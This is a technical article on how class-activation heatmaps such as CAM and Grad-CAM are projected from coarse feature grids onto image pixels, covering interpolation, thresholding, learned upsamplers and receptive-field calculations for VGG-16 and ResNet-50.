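# Projecting Class-Activation Heatmaps onto Input Pixels: Interpolation, Receptive Fields and Overstated Regions

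## Class-activation heatmaps and the grid they are computed on

A class-activation heatmap is a coloured overlay on a photograph or medical scan that marks the regions that contributed to an image classifier's score for one class, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". Researchers use these heatmaps to check what a convolutional neural network relied on to classify an image. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original method, class activation mapping (CAM). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended it to networks that CAM could not handle.

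Both methods compute their scores on a coarse grid, often 7×7 or 14×14, while the image may have 224×224 pixels. Laying the heatmap over the image therefore requires a projection, a rule that turns scores on grid positions into scores on pixels. The same grid can colour a small patch of the image or most of it, depending on the projection.

### From pixels to cells

The grid comes from the way a convolutional network processes an image. VGG-16 is a convenient example because its layers follow one another in a single sequence. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced it for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. The network's input is an image of 224×224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel.

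A convolutional layer applies kernels, which are small blocks of weights set during training. A kernel in VGG-16's first layer covers 3×3 pixels and all three colours, so it has 27 weights. The kernel slides across the input, and at each position the layer multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products to get one number. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) defines the stride as the distance between two consecutive positions of the kernel.

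The first layer has 64 kernels, so it produces 64 numbers, called activations, at every position. One kernel's activations across all positions form a channel, and all the channels together form a grid called the layer's feature map (some papers use that name for each channel separately). A cell is one position in the grid, with the activations of all its channels. After each convolution, VGG-16 applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer's kernels then run over the resulting feature map instead of the image.

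VGG-16's convolutions use a stride of 1 and a one-pixel border of padding, so they don't change the size of the grid. Five max-pooling layers shrink it. Each keeps only the largest activation in every non-overlapping 2×2 window of a channel, which halves the height and width. Four of these layers come before the last convolutional layer, so the grid shrinks from 224 cells a side to 112, 56, 28 and finally 14. The last convolutional layer's feature map therefore has 196 cells and 512 channels. The fifth max-pooling layer reduces the grid to 7×7, and three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then compute the class scores.

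One step on the 14×14 grid corresponds to 16 pixels in the image. This is the cumulative stride, the product of the strides of all layers so far (here 2×2×2×2, since the convolutions all have stride 1). *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses the term "effective stride" for the same quantity and gives a formula for the centre of the image region that feeds each cell. For VGG-16, the formula puts the first centre at 7.5 along each axis, counting pixels from 0, and the others at 23.5, 39.5 and so on up to 215.5. These are exactly the centres of the 16×16-pixel tiles formed by cutting the image into 14 rows and 14 columns.

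A cell's value depends on an input region much larger than its own tile, because every 3×3 kernel between the input and the grid mixes in values from neighbouring positions.

### Class activation mapping

Class scores normally carry no location information. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers combine all positions into one number per class. Zhou and colleagues recovered the locations by replacing these layers with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its average over all cells, followed by a single layer of weights.

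Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. Global average pooling gives

$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

and the score for class $c$, before the softmax function that converts scores into probabilities, is a weighted sum of these averages:

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

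The second form only swaps the order of the two sums, but now the part in brackets belongs to a single cell. It is that cell's share of the class score, and the grid of these shares is the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum, without the $1/Z$, and set the bias (a constant added to the score) to zero, so the map adds up exactly to the class score. With the average, the score is the mean of the map, and the ranking of the cells stays the same.

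A 2×2 grid with two channels illustrates the calculation. The first channel has activations 4 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row. The second has 0 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 0 in the bottom row. The channel averages are 2 and 1, so with class weights of 1 and 2, the class score is 1·2 + 2·1 = 4. Applying the same weights at each cell and summing over the channels gives a map with 4 and 4 in the top row and 6 and 2 in the bottom row. The mean of the map is also 4, and the bottom-left cell contributed most to the score.

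Because each cell has its own class score, the cells can be treated as separate small classifiers. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues did this in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), using a network that identified which of three hospital systems a chest X-ray came from. They computed a class probability for each cell of a 7×7 grid. Across 100 X-rays from one of the systems, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells each predicted the right system with at least 95% probability. To make the strongest cells stand out in individual images, they subtracted the mean from the map. A heatmap can therefore be broad even before it is projected onto the input pixels, because the evidence is spread over many cells.

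After changing the architecture, Zhou and colleagues had to fine-tune the networks on 1.3 million images. The modified VGG network's top prediction was wrong for 33.4% of validation images, compared with 31.2% for the original. They also removed layers to keep the grid finer. The original GoogLeNet, another classifier, has a 7×7 grid. In the modified version, which has a 14×14 grid, the error at drawing a box around the right object, allowing five guesses at the class, fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the finer grid, which is plausible, although the modified network also had an extra convolutional layer.

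### Grad-CAM and the cell-by-cell formula

Grad-CAM needs no retraining. It replaces the weights $w^c_k$, which exist only in networks with global average pooling, with gradients. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score $y^c$ changes when one activation changes slightly, and backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, supplies it for every activation at once. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradients of each channel over all positions to get one weight per channel, and then combine the channels as before:

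$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The ReLU discards cells with negative scores, on the reasoning that they probably belong to other classes. In one test, removing it raised the error at drawing a box around the right object from 59.7% to 75.0%.

The formula works at any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one, where the channels respond to object parts instead of simple local patterns and the activations still have positions. In VGG-16, maps from earlier layers had finer grids but localised the object less accurately. Using the last layer therefore means accepting a coarse grid. When a segmentation system that started from Grad-CAM maps missed the thin frames of bicycles, Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the maps' 14×14 resolution was the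 cause.

A variant skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the channels within the cell:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, derived this formula by approximating the class score as a linear function of the activations. They got their best results without a ReLU. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed the same product under the name HiResCAM.

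The two formulas can disagree even on the small grid from before. If the activations stay the same but the network now ends in one fully connected layer with a separate weight for every activation, the gradients are those weights and can differ from cell to cell. In the table, they average 1 for the first channel and 2 for the second, and Grad-CAM uses these averages as its channel weights.

| Cell | Activations (channels 1, 2) | Gradients (channels 1, 2) | Grad-CAM, before ReLU | Cell by cell |
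|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, 0 | 3, 2 | 1·4 + 2·0 = 4 | 3·4 + 2·0 = 12 |
| Top right | 2, 1 | −1, 0 | 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 | −1·2 + 0·1 = −2 |
| Bottom left | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1·0 + 2·3 = 6 | 1·0 + 2·3 = 6 |
| Bottom right | 2, 0 | 1, 4 | 1·2 + 2·0 = 2 | 1·2 + 4·0 = 2 |

The cell-by-cell column adds up to 18, the class score without the bias. The top-left cell contributed two thirds of that score. Grad-CAM instead ranks the bottom-left cell highest, and it gives the top-right cell a positive score even though that cell lowered the total. This error arises in the grid, before any projection onto the input pixels.

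When a network ends in global average pooling and one layer of weights, every cell of a channel has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Draelos and Carin show that CAM, Grad-CAM and the cell-by-cell formula then give identical maps, apart from a constant factor that rescaling for display removes. This result covers many common classifiers, including ResNets and DenseNets, but not the standard VGG-16. Draelos and Carin also prove that the cell-by-cell map reproduces the calculation of the class score, as in the table, for networks with a single fully connected layer. VGG-16 has three such layers, so the proof does not extend to it.

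### What a coloured region can mean

Suppose VGG-16 classifies a photograph as "dog" and the cell over the dog's ear has by far the highest score in the 14×14 map. A reader could take the patch of colour there as the answer to any of three questions.

- **Where does the cell sit?** The cumulative stride settles this. The cell's centre lies in the middle of a particular 16×16 tile, and this is true for every image.
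- **Which pixels could have changed the cell?** This depends on the kernels and strides of the layers below, and again it is the same for every image. The answer is the theoretical receptive field, which takes in far more than the tile.
- **Which pixels did change it?** This depends on the photograph. Max-pooling shows why: any of the four activations in a window could have been the largest, but only the largest one in this image was passed on, and a slight change to the other three would have made no difference.

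People mostly consult heatmaps to find out which pixels influenced the model's output. *Differential diagnosis of pulmonary Talaromyces marneffei infection and pulmonary tuberculosis*, a study of lung CT scans, presents Grad-CAM maps of two patients as a sign that the model focuses on regions with lesions "rather than background anatomy". The study adds that the maps do not demonstrate recognition of specific features such as an irregular cavity wall. But even the claim that the model focuses on lesions needs more evidence than the position of the highest-valued cells, because a cell centred on a lesion also receives input from the tissue around it.

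The formulas above all stop at the cells, so they cannot be used to answer the question about pixels. The proof by Draelos and Carin also covers only the step from the last feature map to the class score. For the step from the feature map to the image, they rely on the observation that typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. This justifies putting a cell's colour in roughly the right place, but a further rule has to determine how far the colour should spread. CAM and Grad-CAM simply enlarge the grid to the size of the image, and Kim and colleagues object that this has no connection to the number of pixels a cell actually covers.

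If the rule colours too large a region, a patch may cover both a lesion and a label beside it, and a reader cannot tell which of the two the network used. Zech and colleagues found that their hospital-identifying network had learned to detect the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. A network that predicts disease could use the same token wherever it is correlated with higher rates of disease.

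## Enlarging the grid by interpolation

CAM and Grad-CAM overlays are made by enlarging the coarse heatmap with interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres using the scores of nearby cells. The same operation enlarges a thumbnail to fill a screen. Interpolation needs only the heatmap and the size of the image.

### Bilinear interpolation

Most heatmap software uses bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a distance-weighted average of its four nearest cells. Take VGG-16's 14×14 grid, with its cumulative stride of 16 pixels, and put each score at the centre of its 16×16 tile. Apart from a strip along the border, every pixel then lies in a square with a cell centre at each corner. If a pixel lies a fraction $s$ of the way down this square and a fraction $t$ of the way across, its score is

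$$L(x,y) = (1-s)(1-t)\,L_{i,j} + (1-s)\,t\,L_{i,j+1} + s\,(1-t)\,L_{i+1,j} + s\,t\,L_{i+1,j+1}.$$

The four weights are never negative and add up to 1, so no pixel can score higher than the highest cell or lower than the lowest.

The formula can also be read from the side of a single cell. A pixel at a horizontal distance $d_x$ and a vertical distance $d_y$ from the cell's centre receives the cell's score times

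$$\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{|d_x|}{16}\Big)\cdot\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{|d_y|}{16}\Big).$$

Each cell thus puts up a tent over the image, and the overlay is the sum of the tents.

A row of five cells with scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 shows how interpolation spreads a score. The cell centres lie at pixel positions 7.5, 23.5, 39.5, 55.5 and 71.5. The interpolated score is 1 at position 39.5 and falls linearly on both sides, reaching 0.5 eight pixels away and zero 16 pixels away. It is above 0.5 from pixel 32 to pixel 47, the 16 pixels of the cell's own tile, and above zero over twice that width.

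In two dimensions, the cell's score spreads over a footprint of 32×32 pixels, about 2% of a 224×224 image. For a 7×7 grid, the stride is 32 and the footprint is 64×64 pixels, about 8% of the image.

Near the tent's peak, the lines of equal score are close to rhombuses rather than circles. Eight pixels to the side of the peak the score is 0.5, but eight pixels away along the diagonal it is 0.42. The slope also changes abruptly along the row and column through the cell's centre, which can show up as a faint cross. Kim and colleagues found cross and rhombus patterns in Grad-CAM overlays and attribute them to bilinear enlargement.

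### Nearest-neighbour and bicubic enlargement

Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each cell's score to every pixel of its tile. In the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, the 1 becomes a block 16 pixels wide with vertical sides, and a two-dimensional map becomes a mosaic of uniform tiles. *Weakly supervised segmentation models as explainable radiological classifiers for lung tumour detection* uses this method for Grad-CAM maps of 16×16 and 8×8 cells on CT scans. The blocks look crude, but they show how many scores the map contains.

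Bicubic enlargement uses the nearest 16 cells and produces a smoother surface. Along one axis, a common version gives a cell at a distance of $u$ cells the weight

$$W(u)=\begin{cases}1.5|u|^3-2.5|u|^2+1 & |u|\le 1\\ -0.5|u|^3+2.5|u|^2-4|u|+2 & 1<|u|<2\\ 0 & |u|\geq 2.\end{cases}$$

The weights between one and two cells away are negative. In the example row, the score falls to zero at 16 pixels, dips to about −0.07 at 21 and returns to zero at 32, so the footprint is twice as wide as the bilinear one along each axis.

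The negative weights also cause overshoot. For a row of 0, 1, 1, 0, the score halfway between the two middle cells is 1.125. The brightest point of the overlay then lies between two cells and has a higher score than either. Some software uses a version of the formula that produces deeper dips and a larger overshoot.

### Where the corner cells go

Interpolation also requires a convention for placing the outermost cells. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, offers two through its `align_corners` setting.

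With `align_corners=False`, the default, each cell sits at the centre of its tile. In a row of 14 cells on 224 pixels, cell $i$, counting from 0, lies at $16i+7.5$. The eight pixels at each end of the row take the score of the nearest cell. With `align_corners=True`, the first cell lies on the first pixel and the last cell on the last pixel, so cell $i$ lies at $223i/13$ and the spacing grows from 16 to 17.15 pixels.

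| Cell | Position with `False` | Position with `True` | Shift in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 1 | 23.5 | 17.2 | −6.3 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 34.3 | −5.2 |
| 6 | 103.5 | 102.9 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 119.5 | 120.1 | +0.6 |
| 13 | 215.5 | 223 | +7.5 |

The second convention stretches the map outwards, by a negligible amount in the middle of the image and by up to 15.5 pixels at the border for a 7×7 grid. For VGG-16, the first convention is correct because it matches the centres of the image regions that feed the cells. The difference could matter for objects near the border, such as the metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

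### From scores to a visible region

After enlargement, every pixel has a score, but the size of the patch that a reader sees still depends on several further steps.

The width of a coloured patch depends on whether the software sets negative scores to zero before or after interpolation. Grad-CAM does it before, on the coarse grid. Suppose two adjacent cells, 16 pixels apart in the enlarged map, score 1 and −1. If the software sets the negative score to zero first, it interpolates between 1 and 0, and the colour fades out over 16 pixels. If it interpolates first, the score crosses zero halfway, and the colour ends after 8 pixels.

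Most software then rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. This removes all information about the absolute strength of the evidence. A map with scores 100 times smaller produces the same overlay, so a class with hardly any support can have a bright red patch. Unless negative scores are clipped first, rescaling also moves the zero point. Scores of −1, 0 and 3 become 0, 0.25 and 1, so a cell that contributed nothing is coloured a quarter of the way up the scale. The lung tumour study used a single minimum and maximum across five images, which keeps those five comparable.

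A colour scale that runs from blue through green and yellow to red can make a steady slope look like a set of bands, and readers may mistake the border between two hues for the edge of a region.

Thresholding the map selects a region that software can draw a box around. The table shows the results of three thresholds on a 14×14 grid enlarged by bilinear interpolation, where one cell has a positive score and the rest are zero.

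| Threshold, as a share of the cell's score | Pixels above it | Smallest box around them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 492 | 26×26 |
| 50% | 164 | 16×16 |
| 80% | 24 | 6×6 |

The largest region has 20 times as many pixels as the smallest, although the network's calculation was the same in all three cases. With nearest-neighbour enlargement, the region would have 256 pixels at every threshold.

Some studies choose a percentage of the pixels instead. In one test, Kim and colleagues kept the top 50% of each image, because a method that colours more of the image also leaves more of it visible when the map is used as a mask. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) describes boxes around the top 5%, which are common in networks that compare image parts with learned examples. A percentile fixes the area in advance, even if fewer pixels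 score above zero. Five percent of a 224×224 image is about 2,509 pixels, but only 1,024 pixels in the one-cell map score above zero.

### What interpolation takes for granted

Interpolation assumes that a cell describes the pixels beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", but accepts it as a rough approximation. Even if an interpolated peak is in the right place, its width depends only on the spacing of the cells.

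The formula uses no other information about the network. Two networks with 14×14 grids get identical tents even if one uses 3×3 kernels and the other uses 11×11 kernels, which make each cell depend on far more pixels. Kim and colleagues therefore propose replacing the tent with a Gaussian of measured width. The tent can be too narrow, because a cell may depend on pixels well outside its 32×32 footprint, or too wide, because a few pixels inside the footprint may account for the cell's entire activation.

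The smooth gradients between cells come from interpolation, not measurement. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, point out that when a 7×7 map grows to 224×224 pixels, interpolation generates 99.9% of the values. Li and colleagues warn that any gradient visible in such an overlay probably comes from the enlargement. If a cell over a lesion scores 1 and its neighbour over healthy tissue scores 0, the colour fades evenly from one centre to the other. It would fade the same way if the network had responded to a sharp edge between them, or to a small spot near the first centre.

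### Finer grids from the network itself

Using the finer grid of an earlier layer reduces the interpolation needed. On VGG-16's 28×28 and 56×56 grids, the bilinear tent shrinks to half or a quarter of its width, but Grad-CAM localises objects less accurately at those layers.

LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, is designed to avoid this loss. Like the cell-by-cell formula, it weights each activation by its own gradient. It then combines the maps of several layers, taking class information from the late layers and fine position from the early ones. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) states that LayerCAM localises significantly better than Grad-CAM, especially for fine structures and textures.

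The added detail comes from activations the network produced at those positions. But early layers respond to many kinds of edges and textures, so a fine line in the map may mark a strong local pattern that mattered little to the class. Jalwana and colleagues avoid early layers for this reason, and cite evidence that combining layers often makes heatmaps worse.

Their own method, CAMERAS, stays with the last convolutional layer and enlarges the input. It works as follows:

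1. Enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000×1,000 pixels, and run the classifier on each version.
2. Discard any version for which the predicted class changes.
3. For the others, take the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer, and enlarge both to the original image size with bilinear interpolation.
4. Average the activations over all versions, and do the same for the gradients.
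5. Multiply the two averages at each pixel, add up the channels, set negative values to zero and rescale to 0–1.

On an image enlarged to 1,000 pixels a side, the last grid of ResNet-50 has about 31 cells a side instead of 7, so neighbouring cells are only about 7 original pixels apart.

Jalwana and colleagues tested the result with the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel falls on the annotated object. The figures are the percentage of hits on two collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO.

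| Network and collection | Grad-CAM | CAMERAS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, VOC | 90.4 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 57.3 | 69.9 |
| VGG-16, VOC | 86.6 | 86.2 |
| VGG-16, COCO | 54.2 | 55.4 |

The gain is large for ResNet-50, but there is almost no gain for VGG-16. The test also uses only one pixel per map, so it can't show whether the fine outlines in CAMERAS maps are correct. A second test, which Jalwana and colleagues designed themselves, gives higher scores to maps that preserve the classifier's confidence with little coloured area. For ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 and Grad-CAM scored 2.33.

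Most of the added detail in CAMERAS comes from the model's responses to enlarged copies of the image, which are different inputs from the original. When an image is enlarged more than four times, the same kernels cover a much smaller part of the object. Jalwana and colleagues argue that finer grids must reduce the interpolation error, which would follow if all the grids sampled one fixed pattern. But enlarging the image can change the pattern, even if the class label stays the same.

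Enlarging activations and gradients separately before multiplying them can also produce nonzero values between cells whose own products are zero. Suppose one cell has activation 1 and gradient 0, and its neighbour has activation 0 and gradient 1. Both products are zero, but halfway between the cells the interpolated activation and gradient are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25.

Results from vision transformers also suggest caution about enlarged inputs. These networks cut an image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and compute a list of numbers for each patch, so they also produce a coarse feature map. *FeatUp* (2024) compared several ways of refining these maps on 2,000 photographs. For each heatmap, the test kept the top 50% of the pixels, blurred the rest and measured the average percentage drop in the classifier's confidence. The drop was 10.24% with bilinear enlargement and 13.66% with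 an enlarged input, so the finer grid gave the worse map. The test used a single enlarged input without the averaging in CAMERAS, and the result may not carry over to convolutional networks.

### Upsamplers that use the image

A newer family of methods enlarges the feature map with the help of the original photograph, and computes the heatmap afterwards. The simpler of the two variants in *FeatUp* extends a technique called joint bilateral upsampling. The features at pixel $p$ are a weighted average of the coarse features at nearby positions $q$:

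$$F_{\text{high}}(p)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q} F_{\text{low}}(q)\; k_{\text{colour}}\big(G(p),G(q)\big)\; k_{\text{distance}}(p,q).$$

Here $G$ is the photograph, $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1, and $k_{\text{distance}}$ shrinks with distance, much like the tent. The new factor, $k_{\text{colour}}$, is large where a small trained network scores the image at $p$ and $q$ as similar. Bilinear interpolation would give 0.5 to a pixel halfway between a cell with score 1 and a cell with score 0. With the new weights, the pixel might get 0.9 if its colour matches the first cell's surroundings much better than the second's. The heatmap then changes abruptly at the edge of the object.

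The training procedure shifts, zooms and flips each image slightly and records the model's own coarse features for every version. It then adjusts the upsampler until the fine feature map, after the same changes and a learned blurring step, reproduces all the coarse features. Because a small shift moves an object's edge from one cell to the next, the recorded features contain some real information about positions within a cell.

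The second variant fits a small network to a single image. The network takes each pixel's position and colour as input and outputs the features. It uses shifted copies of the image it explains, so more of its detail can come from the model's responses. But it also relies heavily on colour for its sharpness, which is risky. In one failure in *FeatUp*, the pattern of a rug appeared in the feature map, although it had nothing to do with the identity of any object.

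In the test with blurred pixels, confidence dropped by 9.83% with the first variant and 8.84% with the second, compared with 10.24% for bilinear enlargement. Both variants are improvements, but the first improves the result by 0.41 points, which is less than the 0.45-point difference between bilinear enlargement and the unenlarged grid.

In *JAFAR*, Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025) replaced the local average with attention, which compares every pixel with every cell and turns the similarities into weights. They described each pixel using its colour and texture, and each cell using both the image and the coarse features. They also tested upsamplers on Grad-CAM. In the table, "complexity" grows with the amount of colour in the map, and ADCC is a combined score where higher is better.

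| Method | Average drop in confidence (%) | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 19.0 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Input enlarged 8 times | 48.8 | 38.0 | 59.5 |
| FeatUp | 15.3 | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| JAFAR | 17.4 | 44.1 | 73.3 |

JAFAR's lead of 11.6 points comes mostly from its lower complexity. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three quantities: 100 minus the average drop, 100 minus the complexity, and a measure of how little the map changes when the classifier sees only the highlighted parts. If JAFAR had bilinear's complexity, it would score about 62.5, less than a point above bilinear. JAFAR's maps are therefore more compact, and the classifier stays confident when it sees only the smaller highlighted area. This is a real advantage, but it may arise either because the network used exactly those pixels or because a cleanly cut-out object is easy to recognise, and the test can't distinguish these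 explanations.

JAFAR and the first FeatUp variant compute each pixel's features as a weighted average of the coarse features. When the heatmap is a weighted sum of channels, as in CAM, each pixel's score is then the same weighted average of the cells' scores. The upsampler can move colour from one side of an edge to the other, but it adds no new evidence about the class, which is a reason to read the enlarged heatmap cautiously.

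*AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of how much the image contributes. Its upsampler also averages coarse features, but only within a window around each pixel. It processes every channel separately with the same small filters and then averages the results, so one trained upsampler works for networks with any number of channels. The main test used a single layer of weights on top of the enlarged features to label every pixel of a photograph with an object class. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. On COCO, bilinear enlargement scored 59.48, FeatUp 61.95, JAFAR 61.82 and AnyUp 62.16.

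Wimmer and colleagues also removed the coarse features from the weight calculation, so that only position and colour determined which cells contributed to each pixel. The score was still 61.97, so edges and colours in the photograph were enough for about 93% of the improvement over bilinear enlargement. This helps with labelling objects, because the correct labels follow the objects' edges. But a classifier may have used only part of an object, or something beside it, and a heatmap that follows the object's edges would then be wrong despite looking sharp.

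Learned upsamplers can also alter the features so much that the original classifier no longer fits them. Wimmer and colleagues tested this by applying weights trained on the coarse features directly to the enlarged ones. On another collection of photographs, bilinear enlargement scored 39.73 and AnyUp 40.83, but LoftUp, a competing method, scored only 4.27. With new weights trained on its features, LoftUp scored 42.02. An upsampler that labels objects well with new weights can therefore still be useless for explaining an existing classifier.

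A later paper, *Upsample Anything* (2025), raises the related concern that upsamplers such as JAFAR, LoftUp and AnyUp, which are trained on a large collection of images, do less well on unfamiliar kinds of images, networks and resolutions, although they often generalise reasonably well. Medical scans are likely to be unfamiliar to an upsampler trained on everyday photographs. They also contain sharp edges with no diagnostic meaning, such as the outline of a metal token. An image-guided upsampler could fit a patch of colour neatly to such an outline even when the coarse heatmap only placed the evidence somewhere nearby.

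## The theoretical receptive field: every pixel that could influence a cell

The theoretical receptive field contains every pixel that could affect a cell. Unlike the bilinear footprint, it depends on the layers below the cell, whose kernel sizes, strides and padding determine its size and position. For a cell in a typical heatmap, it covers a large part of the image.

### Computing size, stride and centre

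Rows and columns follow the same rules, so we only need to calculate the receptive field along one axis. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* derives a recursion that starts at the layer of interest and works back to the image. Working from the image up to that layer gives the same numbers, and also gives the receptive field of each intermediate layer.

Let $r_l$ be the width of a cell's field in layer $l$, $S_l$ the cumulative stride, and $c_l$ the centre of the first cell's field. If the layer has kernel size $k_l$, stride $s_l$ and padding $p_l$, then

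$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l-1)\,S_{l-1},\qquad S_l = s_l\,S_{l-1},\qquad c_l = c_{l-1} + \Big(\frac{k_l-1}{2}-p_l\Big)S_{l-1}.$$

A pixel covers only itself, so the calculation starts with $r_0=1$, $S_0=1$ and $c_0=0$.

The first formula adds one cumulative stride for every extra cell that the kernel covers. A 3×3 kernel takes in one more cell on each side, and neighboring cells are $S_{l-1}$ pixels apart in the image, so the field grows by $2S_{l-1}$. A ReLU works on each value separately, like a kernel of size 1, so it adds nothing.

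The third formula gives the centre's position. A 3×3 kernel with one cell of padding leaves the centre in place, because (3−1)/2 − 1 = 0. A 2×2 pooling window without padding has no middle cell, so the centre moves by half a step.

For VGG-16, the calculation runs as follows.

| Layers added | Field width | Cumulative stride | First centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 convolutions, pooling | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
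| 2 convolutions, pooling | 16 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 convolutions, pooling | 44 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 3 convolutions, pooling | 100 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 3 convolutions | 196 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Pooling | 212 | 32 | 15.5 |

The late layers add most of the receptive field's width. VGG-16's first convolution adds 2 pixels and each of its last three adds 32, although all of them use 3×3 kernels.

### How much of the image a field covers

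A 196×196-pixel field has 38,416 pixels, about 77% of a 224×224 image. The four cells in the middle of the 14×14 grid have fields that lie entirely inside the image. For cells nearer the border, part of the field falls on the padding. The top-left cell's field runs from −90 to 105 along each axis, so it covers only 106×106 pixels of the image, or 22%.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, summarise a layer by its mean receptive field, the average share of the image that its cells' fields cover. They report 52.5% for VGG-16 after the last pooling layer, and the recursion reproduces this figure. The seven fields along one axis contain 122, 154, 186, 212, 186, 154 and 122 image pixels. Their average is 162.3 pixels, or 72.4% of 224, and squaring that share gives 52.5%. The same calculation for the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM usually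 takes its map, gives 46.7%.

The table compares these fields with the bilinear footprint. VGG-13 has three fewer convolutional layers than VGG-16, and VGG-19 has three more.

| Layer | Grid | Bilinear footprint | Field of a central cell | Mean receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, fourth pooling | 14×14 | 2% | 20% | 15.7% |
| VGG-16, last convolution | 14×14 | 2% | 77% | 46.7% |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling | 7×7 | 8% | 49% | 33.5% |
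| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 7×7 | 8% | 90% | 52.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 7×7 | 8% | 100% | 70.4% |

The first two rows have the same grid, but the field of a central cell is almost four times as large after three more convolutions. On the 7×7 grids, a central cell depends on at most half of the image in VGG-13 and can depend on all of it in VGG-19.

### Where the centres fall

VGG-16's centres match PyTorch's default setting, `align_corners=False`, but ResNet-50's do not. The version in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, begins with a 7×7 convolution padded by 3 and a 3×3 pooling layer padded by 1. All later convolutions are either 3×3 with a padding of 1 or 1×1 with none. In each case the padding equals $(k_l-1)/2$, so the first cell's centre stays at pixel 0. The last layer's cumulative stride is 32, so the seven centres are at 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192.

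| Cell | Centre of its field | Position with `align_corners=False` | Position with `align_corners=True` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 96 | 111.5 | 111.5 |
| 6 | 192 | 207.5 | 223 |

With the default setting, the overlay therefore shows every cell 15.5 pixels too far right and 15.5 pixels too low, about 7% of the image's width. The other setting places the first cell correctly but misplaces the last one by 31 pixels.

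*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a 224×224 input causes uneven padding at every downsampling layer of a ResNet. This happens because 224 is even. For example, when a 3×3 kernel with stride 2 moves along a row of 112 cells with one cell of padding at each end, its windows are centred on cells 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 110. The first window includes the padding on the left, but the last covers cells 109 to 111 and never reaches the padding on the right. VGG networks avoid the problem because their 2×2 pooling layers have no padding.

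A 225×225-pixel image restores the symmetry. ResNet-50 then produces an 8×8 grid with centres every 32 pixels from 0 to 224, the last pixel, so `align_corners=True` places every cell correctly.

*Network Dissection* (2017) compares the maps of individual channels with pixel-by-pixel labels of visual concepts. It enlarges the maps with bilinear interpolation, anchoring each value at the centre of its receptive field. This more general remedy removes the shift for any network whose receptive-field centres are known.

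The correction is exact for the theoretical receptive field, but the pixels with the most influence may not lie symmetrically around its centre. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the kernels in each layer of several ResNets trained on 224×224 images and found a few strongly lopsided averages next to downsampling layers. Retraining on 225×225 images greatly reduced the asymmetry and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%. In a network with lopsided kernels, pixels on one side of a receptive field may have more influence than those on the other, so moving the heatmap by 15.5 pixels could overcorrect or undercorrect.

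In a ResNet, skip connections add each block's input to the output of its convolutions, so many paths lead from the image to each cell. The largest field among these paths counts as the cell's field. This calculation works if all paths have the same cumulative stride and the same centres, as in ResNet-50. Otherwise, the field can differ in size from cell to cell. In a toy network from *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, one cell depends on six inputs and its neighbour on five. Carmichael and colleagues avoid the problem by tracing each cell's field separately.

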